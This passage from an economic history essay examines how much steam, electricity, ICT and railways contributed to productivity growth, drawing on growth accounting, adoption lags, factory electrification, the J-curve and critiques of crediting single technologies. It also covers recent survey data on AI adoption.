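The income shares for steam leave out ships, and the electricity figures measure growth in total electrical capital rather than capital per worker, which makes electricity's contribution look slightly larger. Including spillovers in factories, electricity's peak contribution would be between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points a year, depending on whose estimate is right.

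ICT had by far the largest effect on growth. Steam and ICT each accounted for 3.3 percent of income at one stage, but at that stage ICT added 0.68 percentage points to annual growth and steam added about 0.4. Quality-adjusted prices explain up to 0.2 points of that gap. The rest reflects how quickly computers became cheaper and how fast firms bought them.

Steam's contribution lasted longest, staying at 0.2 points a year or more for 80 years, though it never exceeded half a point. ICT contributed more than a point a year only during the surge. But it added slightly more to American productivity in total over the 21 years before 1995, at 0.77 points a year, than over the nine years of the surge.

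## Why do the gains take decades to arrive?

Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine. Electricity's largest contribution to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts reports both lags and thinks the gains from ICT arrived faster. But the length of a lag depends on which events the historian chooses as the start and end.

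| Technology | Starting point | Start of the largest gains | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | About 1850 | 140 years |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | About 1850 | 80 years |
| Electricity | Edison's New York power supply, 1882 | About 1920 | 40 years |
| ICT | First commercial computers, about 1950 | 1995 | 45 years |
| ICT | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 | 25 years |

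Edquist and Henrekson put the lag at 40 to 50 years for both electricity and ICT, which would mean ICT was no faster than electricity. Crafts makes a different point, that long before its surge, ICT was already adding more to annual growth than steam did at its peak.

Edquist and Henrekson also warn that economists identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. Measured lags therefore come only from technologies that eventually raised productivity. A new technology that has not yet done so may be at an early stage or may never do so, and economists can't tell which from the historical lags.

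### When the old technology is cheaper

Early steam engines spread slowly because water power was cheaper for many manufacturers. Watt's engines used a lot of coal, and they did not become cheaper to buy for decades. By Crafts's figures, an engine cost £56 per horsepower in 1800 and £60 in 1830, before the price fell to £37 in 1850 and £15 in 1910. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and it did not overtake water in use until the 1860s.

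Steam power could become cheaper only after other advances, including the stronger boilers that high-pressure engines needed. Engineers worked much harder to raise the pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why higher pressure saved coal. The highest pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

Factories did not have to change much to use steam. Devine (1983) points out in *From Shafts to Wires* that a steam engine turned the same kinds of shafts and belts as a waterwheel. For factory engines, then, most of the lag came from the cost of early models. The main benefits of electricity, by contrast, came only after manufacturers had redesigned their factories.

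### How factories electrified

The shafts and belts that carried power through a steam-driven factory determined its layout. The main shafts ran the whole length of each floor, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the overhead shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room.

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

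In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off one department while another kept running, and a typical factory used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so even a 25 percent saving on fuel would have cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

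Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, saved more energy than group drive but required five to seven times as much motor capacity. A motor that drove a group needed only enough power for the group's average load plus a margin, whereas an individual motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The main benefits of unit drive were in factory design and had little to do with power. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, install cranes and skylights where the shafts had hung, and extend one part of a factory without stopping production in the rest.

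In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early adopters speaking to engineers, so they probably exaggerate the typical gain. But even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the saving on fuel.

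Engineers understood these benefits by about 1900, but unit drive became common only after the First World War, partly because machine makers had to redesign their products. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Cheap electricity also took time to arrive. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Utilities then built larger power stations with steam turbines, and by 1919 they supplied the power for 57 percent of factory motor capacity. David and Wright report that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially.

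Existing factories caused a further delay. David and Wright argue that replacing a serviceable building full of shafts and belts was unprofitable, so many owners added motors to what they had. Owners could take full advantage of unit drive only when they built new plants, often with a single storey. The 1920s were a good time to make that investment.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. More than half of this power was already electric before manufacturing productivity surged. Output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. This fits the view that the gains depended on how factories used their motors. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded how many factories used each type of drive. Devine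 inferred the timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

The economist Paul David sees a similar delay with computers. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he argues that firms in the 1980s gave their employees personal computers without changing how the organisation worked. Owning a computer could cost ten times its purchase price, partly because employees had to learn the software and the firm had to provide support. Personal computers also displaced single-task machines, such as word processors, that might have raised productivity in those tasks more directly.

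David thinks such transitions typically take decades and may fail, since firms can spend heavily on methods they later abandon. This explanation is hard to test while a transition is under way, because productivity figures would be disappointing whether the explanation was right or the technology was overrated.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business also distorts the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note that firms adopting a general-purpose technology must train workers, design new procedures and develop new products. This work creates lasting assets, but national accounts largely leave these assets out of output, so measured TFP is too low while firms are building them. Later the assets help produce goods that the accounts do count, but the accounts omit the assets as an input, so measured TFP growth is too high.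 Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop making products and reorganise the firm instead. Their work is worth as much as the products they would have made, so after two years the firm has an unrecorded asset worth 10 units. The five then return to making products, and the asset adds 10 percent of its value, or one unit, to output each year.

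| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making products | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising the firm | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 101 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 95 | 101 |
| True TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 5 percent and then jumps by more than 6 percent. True TFP does not change, because the firm produced an asset during the dip, and the extra unit afterwards is the return on that asset. A useful technology would raise true TFP as well, but the measurement error would still make the gain look later and more sudden than it was. The error in TFP growth disappears in the long run, when firms add to these assets at a steady rate.

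Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of the unrecorded assets from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than the firm has spent on recorded assets such as computers, they treat the difference as the value of the unrecorded investment that went with those assets. This assumes that investors value firms correctly. A stock market bubble would look like hidden investment, and so could profits from a lack of competition.

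With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. That means the official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. They also understated growth before 2004, by at least as much per year unless the 11.3 percent gap took more than about 35 years to build up. The J-curve therefore does little to explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004.

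Some of the dip may also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. Plants that used more AI had lower TFP at first. They also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that production itself was disrupted. About half of the TFP loss at older plants was linked to dropping management practices that had worked well.

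The size of the loss is uncertain. In a simple comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use is associated with 1.33 percent lower TFP. A method intended to isolate cause and effect puts the loss at about 44 percent, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the right expertise. McElheran and colleagues do not consider that figure typical. Early adopters later grew faster on average, but this result covers only surviving businesses, so it may overstate the eventual gains.

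### Is adoption getting faster?

Most evidence suggests that new technologies now spread sooner. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

David and Wright estimate that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the 20th century. The productivity surge came about two decades later for electricity but within a decade for computers. David and Wright had warned against using the similarity to make forecasts.

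Crafts attributes the faster gains to better science, more research spending and more developed capital markets. He expected AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity had, though still after a delay, according to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021).

People have taken up AI quickly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes. AI could spread faster partly because people already had the computers and internet connections it needs.

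These figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. Firms' use looks much shallower. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants, which found that 22.8 percent used some AI in 2021. The figure was far lower when weighted by how intensively they used it. Adoption has grown rapidly since then, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based on analysis mostly completed in June 2026, concludes that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

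A firm whose employees use a chatbot within their existing routines is like the Taftville mill, which had electric power but still worked in the old way. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise before they can use AI for complex work, because the systems need information that is scattered across the business. So fast adoption by individuals doesn't show that firms now reorganise any faster.

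### From one country to the world

Countries that adopt a technology late can sometimes catch up quickly by copying a developed version. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, still far below the American rate of more than 5 percent in the 1920s. David and Wright think American employers benefited from a large supply of high-school graduates, who could learn new routines easily.

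A country can catch up in how widely a technology has spread and still lag in how much people use it. British factories had switched to electric power but still used much less electricity per worker than American ones, according to Ristuccia and Solomou's figures. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern across many technologies. Over the past two centuries, poor countries' delay in adopting technologies has shrunk relative to rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened.

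AI use is also uneven so far. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, while India's was only 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. The data cover one company's product, so the exact ratios may not hold for AI in general.

When a technology spreads unevenly across countries, world growth rises by less but for longer. If a technology raises each country's growth by one percentage point for 20 years and every country starts at once, world growth rises by one point for 20 years. If the starting dates are instead spread evenly over 60 years, the countries benefiting at any one time produce at most a third of world output, so world growth rises by only about a third of a point.

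The United States produces about 15 percent of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, and about a quarter at market exchange rates. If growth elsewhere stays the same, a rise in American growth immediately raises world growth by the size of that rise multiplied by the American share.

| Rise in American growth | Rise in world growth, 15% share | Rise in world growth, 25% share |
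|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.15 points | 0.25 points |
| 1.6 points, as in 1995–2004 | 0.24 points | 0.40 points |
| 28 points, from 2% to 30% a year | 4.2 points | 7.0 points |

A repeat of the surge of 1995–2004 would therefore be hard to see in world growth, which varies so much from year to year. Explosive growth would be obvious even if only one country had it. If the United States, with its 15 percent share of world output, grew at 30 percent a year, world growth would immediately rise from about 3 to 7 percent a year. Within eight years, the United States would produce half of world output, and world growth would be about 17 percent. This calculation holds relative prices fixed. In practice, the goods that the United States produced in abundance would become cheaper, so its share would rise more slowly.

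## Can one technology's share be separated from the rest?

Estimates of what the United States would have lost without railways in 1890 range from 2.7 to 26.7 percent of GDP. Economists have studied American railways more thoroughly than almost any other historical technology, and the estimates use much the same freight rates. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how the rest of the economy would have adjusted, and the same uncertainty affects estimates for every other technology.

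### Freight costs and land values

In 1964 Robert Fogel challenged what early historians had often presumed, that the American economy could not have grown without railways. He estimated the social saving on farm goods, which is the extra cost of moving the crops of 1890 by river, canal and wagon alone. His freight rates, listed in Hornbeck (2025), *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, were 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Rivers were therefore cheaper than railways wherever they ran in the right direction. Railways saved money mainly by shortening the wagon journey, since 20 miles by wagon cost as much as about 730 miles by rail.

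*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) breaks Fogel's estimate into three losses. Without railways, shipping farm goods from the main Midwestern markets to the East and South would have cost $73 million more a year. Farmers within 40 miles of a waterway would have paid up to $94 million more a year to reach those Midwestern markets. Fogel assumed that farmers further away would have had to abandon their land, which was worth $154 million a year in rent. These losses add up to $321 million, or 2.7 percent of national output. Fogel considered this an upper limit, because people would have shipped less at the higher rates and new canals could have reached much of the abandoned land.

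Donaldson and Hornbeck replaced the 40-mile rule with a measure of each county's access to markets. In a simplified form, it is:

MA(c) = Σ L(d) × τ(c,d)^(−θ)

The sum covers every other county d. L(d) is that county's population, and τ(c,d) is the cost of getting goods there, so a value of 1.1 means freight adds 10 percent to the price. The exponent θ (theta) determines how quickly trade shrinks as freight gets more expensive. If θ is about 3, then compared with free delivery, freight that adds 10 percent to the price cuts a county's weight in the sum by a quarter, and freight that doubles the price cuts it to an eighth.

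Railway companies may have built lines where they expected growth, so comparing counties with and without railways could mislead. But a county's market access also changes when a line opens hundreds of miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that a 1 percent rise in market access between 1870 and 1890 raised the value of farmland by about 1.1 percent, and the results held when they used only changes caused by distant lines. By this estimate, removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 63.5 percent. Farmland was worth 5.35 percent of national output a year, so the annual loss would have been 3.4 percent of output. In the version published in 2016, the estimate is 3.2 percent.

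The two methods give very similar results, but both mainly measure effects on farming. Even if all American farmland had become worthless, the land-value method would have shown a loss of only 5.35 percent, so it could not have shown that railways were essential to the whole economy.

### Market distortions and population

Fogel's method assumes that the economy is efficient, so that the last dollar a firm spends on materials or wages produces one dollar of output. If higher freight costs make a firm shrink, society loses little, because the workers and materials are worth as much elsewhere. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) drops this assumption. It uses census data on American manufacturing from 1860 to 1880 and finds that firms in the average county spent only 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales.

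Suppose a mill can turn an extra $80 of inputs into an extra $100 of flour. It may still not expand, because it can't borrow the money or because it prefers to sell less at a higher price. If a railway brings new customers and the mill then grows, the economy gains $20 on every $100 of extra flour. This gain doesn't appear in freight savings, and it need not appear in land values either.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg found this pattern in census data. Counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than others between 1860 and 1880 had 20 percent more growth in productivity. They define productivity as a county's total surplus of output over the cost of inputs, which can rise simply because firms whose output is worth more than their inputs cost get bigger. Most of the gain came from greater use of inputs, and total factor productivity hardly changed.

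The estimate of the national loss without railways starts with the product of three numbers. The average gap between what inputs add and what they cost was about 13 cents per dollar of output. The use of inputs in the average county would have fallen by 1.11 in logarithms, or about two-thirds. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because firms also sell to one another. The product, 0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6, is 0.234 in logarithms, or a loss of about 21 percent. The loss rises to 26.7 percent of GDP when differences between counties are included, because activity would have moved away from the counties with the largest gaps.

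The use of inputs falls so far because people in the model can leave the country or never arrive. The main estimate assumes that workers' real incomes would have been the same without the railroads, because fewer immigrants would have come. This requires an 1890 population 66 percent smaller than the actual one. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also report estimates in which population falls by less.

| Assumption about population | Change in population | Change in workers' real income | Loss of productivity |
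|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | −32.7% | 5.5% |
| No immigrants, and no white American-born children of immigrants | −33% | −22% | 14% |
| Partial response, based on movement within the US | −51% | −13% | 20% |
| Full response | −66% | 0% | 26.7% |

These losses don't include the extra cost of freight. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent to the 5.5 percent for a fixed population gives 8.2 percent, so market distortions alone make the loss about three times his estimate. Allowing the population to shrink triples it again.

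The 5.5 percent figure also understates how much workers gained from railways. Without railways, if the same number of people had crowded into the areas near waterways, each would have had less land to work with and paid more for goods, and real incomes would have fallen by a third.

### Objections to the highest estimate

The estimated loss of 26.7 percent depends on treating the whole gap between sales and costs as a distortion. The census recorded wages and materials, but Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to estimate the cost of capital by multiplying its reported value by a mortgage interest rate that averaged 8 percent. Any cost that the census missed would look like a distortion and raise the estimated loss. The gap for capital matters little, since removing it still leaves a loss of 23.4 percent. The gap for materials matters most, and the loss would be zero if there were no gaps.

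There is less evidence for the rest of the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no comparable data on farming, so they assumed that farms in each county were as distorted as its factories. If farming was efficient instead, the estimated loss falls to 16.5 percent. The estimate also depends on the assumed price of the goods railways carried. It is 23.2 percent at $50 a ton and 36.1 percent at $20.

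The published margin of error, 24.7 to 26.9 percent, reflects only uncertainty in measuring the gaps. Summaries of other versions of the study gave losses of 25 percent (Becker Friedman Institute) and 28 percent (NBER), so changes in the analysis moved the result by more than the margin of error.

The largest uncertainty is how many people would have lived in the United States without the railways. If the population had responded fully to their absence, it would have been between its actual 1840 and 1870 levels in 1890. Hornbeck and Rotemberg could not estimate how many immigrants came because of the railways, and they think the truth lies between no response and a full one. The answer matters more for American output than for world output, because an Irish or German worker who stayed at home would still have produced something there, and the calculation doesn't subtract it.

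The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out any effect of railways on invention, technical efficiency in other industries, and how companies organised their management. Canals could not easily have replaced railways. The loss in the full-response case would still have been 23.5 percent even with all the canals Fogel thought feasible.

Manufacturing in well-connected counties grew as the model predicts, which is good evidence for some amplification. A loss of 14 to 20 percent seems more plausible than either extreme, but only if farms were about as distorted as factories. Even the full-response case doesn't make railways the main source of American growth, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that the lines built after 1860 account for roughly one-fifth of the growth in manufacturing productivity.

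Given these distortions, any technology that led manufacturers to expand, such as a better steam engine or a cheaper farm machine, would have produced the same kind of extra gain as railways. An economist who estimated each technology's gain separately could therefore count the same expansion several times.

### Two technologies that need each other

Suppose an economy produces 100 units with neither of two technologies, 110 with technology A alone, 105 with technology B alone, and 140 with both. Together the technologies add 40. Without A, output would fall from 140 to 105, a loss of 35. Without B, it would fall to 110, a loss of 30. Each figure correctly measures what the economy would lose without that one technology, but the two add up to 65, more than the whole gain.

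If each technology gets credit only for what it adds alone, the credit totals 15 units. The remaining 25 exist only when the economy has both technologies.

| How to divide the credit | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each adds alone | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| What the economy loses without each | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| In order, with A first | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| In order, with B first | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Average of the two orders | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 |

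The average in the last row is called the Shapley split, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The shares always add up to the total gain, and every order of arrival is treated as equally likely. That makes it a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't describe what happened historically. Dividing the 25 shared units equally between A and B doesn't show that each technology produced half of them.

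The Shapley split also depends on how people count technologies. Suppose we count A as two inventions, such as a locomotive and a strong rail, each useless without the other. Averaging over all six orders gives each of the three inventions 13.3 units. A's credit rises from 22.5 to 26.7 and B's falls from 17.5 to 13.3, although nothing about the economy has changed.

Estimates of what railways contributed to the American economy also depend on how immigration is treated. Railways drew immigrants to the United States, and immigrants made the railways more valuable by settling land along them. The estimated loss without railways is 5.5 percent if the population stays the same and 26.7 percent if it falls. An economist who removed the immigrants and kept the railways could credit much of the same output to immigration.

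Growth accounting seems to avoid this problem, because its contributions always add up. It does so by dividing history into small steps. In the example, output can be written as:

Y = 100 + 10a + 5b + 25ab

Here a and b measure how far each technology has spread, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The shared term, 25ab, makes up less than 2 percent of the gain when both have spread by only 1 percent, but more than 60 percent when both have spread completely. Over a single year, an economist can therefore ignore the shared term and credit each technology with what it adds at the time.

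When the economist adds up the years, however, the result depends on the order in which A and B spread. If A spreads fully before B starts, A gets 10 units and B gets 30. If they spread at the same pace, A gets 22.5 and B gets 17.5, the same as the Shapley split. The technology that spreads last tends to be credited with the shared gain. Railways, for instance, spread after engineers had spent more than a century improving steam engines. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) acknowledges a related limit of the method, that its estimates are "local" to the path the economy actually followed.

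### The critics of growth accounting

The economist Richard Nelson saw this problem as a reason to doubt growth accounting as a whole. The title of his 1973 article asked whether it was a "New Understanding or Dead End?" *Technology and Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his argument that capital, education and technology are complements, so growth in one raises what the others contribute, and dividing the credit between them makes little sense.

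Moses Abramovitz, one of the first economists to calculate the residual, had already raised a related doubt in a 1952 survey, which Nelson (1994) describes in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*. The survey distinguished the "immediate determinants" of output, such as the amounts of labour and capital, from the forces that change them, including business enterprise, law and politics. Abramovitz observed that putting new knowledge to use almost always requires investment. A new kind of engine adds nothing to output until someone pays to build it, and building more of the old engines brings smaller and smaller gains.

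Nelson's objection is strongest for large changes over long periods and weaker for a single year, when the shared term is small. It also depends on how much the technologies complement each other, which can't be inferred from their being in use at the same time. If A and B together had raised output to only 115, a gain equal to the sum of what each adds alone, every method in the table would credit A with 10 units and B with 5.

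### Capital that technology brings into being

Growth accounting treats capital and technology as separate sources of growth, but better technology also leads to more capital. When firms produce more with the same inputs, incomes rise, and people save and invest part of the increase. In the long run, capital tends to grow about as fast as output. If g(K/L) equals g(Y/L), the basic equation of growth accounting becomes:

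g(Y/L) = g(A) ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year and capital's share of income is 0.35. Labour productivity then grows by 1.54 percent a year. Growth accounting attributes 0.54 percentage points of this, or 35 percent, to capital deepening, even though there would have been no capital deepening without the TFP growth.

Hulten reports that, by the usual growth accounting, TFP in the United States grew by 1.42 percent a year between 1948 and 1966 and explained 34 percent of output growth. When he also counted the capital accumulation that productivity growth had brought about, TFP's contribution rose to 2.67 percent a year, or nearly 64 percent of output growth.

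A similar adjustment raises steam's share of the British acceleration from about 15 percent to 24 percent. The lower figure counts only efficiency gains in engines and railways, which raised steam's contribution to annual growth by 0.12 percentage points after 1830. Dividing this by 0.65, to include the capital that those gains would eventually bring about, gives 0.18 points. Counting all investment in steam equipment raises the share to 35 percent. The adjusted figure is rough, because capital takes decades to catch up, but it is a reasonable compromise between ignoring investment and crediting all of it to steam.

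The adjustment assumes that technology causes investment and not the other way round. Hulten argues that capital and productivity affect each other. Firms learn by using new machines, and research laboratories need buildings and equipment. Some of the growth in TFP therefore depends on investment, so crediting all the extra capital to technology gives technology sole credit for growth that the two produced together.

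Economists have also disagreed about where capital ends and technology begins. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured inputs more carefully, allowing for differences between types of workers and machines, and almost eliminated the American residual. According to Hulten, Edward Denison found that part of this result came from the years they had chosen and part from their use of electricity data to adjust for how intensively firms used their machines. Over the same years as Denison's own estimates, and without that adjustment, the residual was far from zero. Since economists can disagree about whether technology as a whole explains much growth, any estimate of one technology's share is bound to be uncertain.

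### Large changes

Removing a technology is a much larger change than growth accounting was designed to measure. Hulten's theorem, which weights each activity by its sales, can fail badly for large changes, as Baqaee and Farhi found for the oil shocks of the 1970s.

A simple calculation shows how wide the range can be. If an activity that accounts for 4 percent of spending becomes a tenth as productive, its product costs ten times as much. The damage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to other goods when the price rises. The table uses a standard model in which this elasticity is constant.

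| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output if productivity falls by 1% | Loss of output if productivity falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (buyers switch easily) | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.04% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 (buyers switch reluctantly) | 0.04% | 15.3% |
| 0 (buyers can't switch) | 0.04% | 26.5% |

Economists can estimate the effect of a small change in a technology from its share of spending alone, but for a large change, the same share is consistent with losses that differ by a factor of seven. Data from normal years do little to narrow this range, because nobody has observed the economy without the technology.

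Complementarity reduces the gain from improving the activity. If the activity becomes ten times as productive and buyers can't switch, output rises by only 3.7 percent, compared with 9.6 percent in the Cobb–Douglas case. A technology can therefore be essential to the economy even when further improvements in it add little to growth.

This calculation assumes an efficient economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg cite later work by Baqaee and Farhi on economies with distortions, where higher productivity in one industry can also raise output by expanding other industries that were too small. The gains in their railway estimate are of this kind, and would arise even if freight had close substitutes. Shares of spending can therefore understate a technology's importance in two separate ways, and growth accounts do not measure either one.

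### What growth accounting is still good for

Most economists who use growth accounting claim less for it than its critics suggest. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) describes it as a preliminary step towards studying the fundamental causes of growth. It has three uses in that role.

The accounts put an upper limit on the growth that can be credited to a technology directly, through its own equipment and the industry that makes it. Anyone who credits it with more has to find another source for the rest, as economists did when they looked for spillovers from electric motors in American factories. They needed the accounts to know how large those spillovers had to be.

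Growth accounts also put different technologies on the same scale. Steam's peak contribution was about a percentage point a year smaller than ICT's, so anyone who believes steam mattered more has to argue that its indirect effects exceeded ICT's by at least that much.

These estimates may be most useful for ruling out claims that are too large. Steam engines added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth before 1830, when output per worker was growing by about 0.3 percent a year. Tripling steam's contribution, as distortions did for American railways with a fixed population, would still account for only a fifth of that growth. The ninefold or tenfold increase in the full-response case would make steam the main source, but only if most of Britain's workers and materials had been in use because of steam. That is not credible, because water still supplied as much power as steam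 in 1830.

### Which kind of credit survives

A technology's share of growth can still measure its direct effects. The use and production of ICT equipment accounted for about half of the American acceleration of 1995–2004. Some of the other half may also have depended on computers, so without ICT the acceleration might have been less than half as large.

Economists can credit a single technology with the loss its absence would have caused, provided they say what else may change. For example, American productivity in 1890 without railways is estimated to have been 5.5 percent lower with the same population and 26.7 percent lower with a smaller one. Both estimates are meaningful, but neither is a share of growth, and adding such losses across technologies gives a meaningless total.

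A technology can be credited as a trigger only in the weaker sense that growth would have been far slower without it. In the example with two technologies, output would have risen by only 5 units without A and only 10 without B, so a historian could call either one the trigger. This can be true of several technologies in the same acceleration, and of schools, laws or migration. Historians can't test such claims with growth accounts.

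## If no single technology did it, what caused the accelerations?

Economists have proposed several broader causes of growth accelerations. People may have found a better way to invent, or competition may have spread many small improvements through the economy. Coal may have freed production from the limits of farmland, or a growing population may have produced more and more ideas. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different dates for the start of faster growth, so economists can partly test them by checking when growth sped up.

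### A better way of inventing

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that most sources of growth have diminishing returns. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, and the gains from more trade or better institutions also shrink. Economists disagree about whether the same is true of new technology.

Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. An invention that raises output by 10 percent does so once, but a better method of inventing that adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth raises output by 10 percent after 24 years and by almost 50 percent after a century.

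Mokyr explains this change by distinguishing two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge, such as a recipe or a set of drawings, describes how to do something. Propositional knowledge explains why it works. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes his view that inventors before the Industrial Revolution relied mostly on prescriptive knowledge. Because they didn't know why a technique worked, they found it hard to improve the technique, and some wasted effort on perpetual motion machines. Windmills and the printing press had no visible effect on the long-run growth of income per person in England or Sweden before 1700.

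In the 16th and 17th centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments. Science and practice then started to improve each other. Discoveries about air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and understanding how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped steelmakers. Mokyr adds that Britain needed skilled artisans to turn ideas into products, and a society in which established groups could not easily block new methods.

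The best numerical evidence that inventing changed comes from Hanlon's *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022), which examines the occupations of British patent holders. Engineers took out almost no patents before 1760. Their share of patents reached about 10 percent in 1800–10, 20 percent by the 1840s and just under 30 percent by the 1860s. They produced more patents per decade than other inventors, produced better ones by several measures, and worked on a wider range of technologies.

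Hanlon found that the same person became more productive, and worked with more co-inventors, after starting to use the title "engineer", so engineers were more than old-style inventors with a new title. French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise, and many of the engineers who did patent in France were British. Hanlon's explanation is that people who specialise in designing and inventing for a living become better at it than manufacturers who invent occasionally.

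However, patent counts don't show how much the inventions added to output, and Hanlon presents the rise of engineers as only one of several mechanisms. Science also played little part in some famous early inventions. Econlib gives the example of James Hargreaves, a tinkerer who invented the spinning jenny without using scientific principles. The useful-knowledge explanation therefore accounts better for why progress continued than for why it began. Conversable Economist's blog post on the prize, *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), objects that innovation-driven growth is "not yet fully explained".

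### Many small improvements

The American innovation system that Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer credit with growth in the early 20th century relied on competition. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a model of such competition in 1992. In their model, the firm with the best product earns high profits until a rival makes a better one, and the hope of those profits leads firms to spend money on research. But the more they all spend, the sooner each leader loses its position, which makes research less profitable. The balance between these effects determines how fast the economy grows. Growth can accelerate if something changes the balance, such as a law that makes it easier for new firms to enter a market.

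A large number of skilled workers can also speed up growth, because a new machine is rarely profitable in its first version. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) argue that Britain led in technology because it had many craftsmen who could adapt and improve new machines, and that these small improvements made the major inventions profitable.

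The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 1920s, when productivity grew fast in every American manufacturing industry that Bakker and colleagues measured. Britain before 1830 fits less well. Many economic historians now think that its early advances came, as *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* puts it, "in a trickle in a few tiny sectors". Critics such as Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson dispute this.

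Competition and skilled workers also can't by themselves explain why American productivity growth rose in the 1920s, because the country had them before and after that decade.

### Less dependence on land

E. A. Wrigley argued that land limited all earlier economies, and the model used by Bouscasse and colleagues gives a way to estimate how much. In that model, 1 percent more land would have raised English output by 0.54 percent before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29 percent in 1860. With the amount of land fixed, doubling both workers and capital would therefore have raised output by 38 percent before the Industrial Revolution and by 64 percent in 1860.

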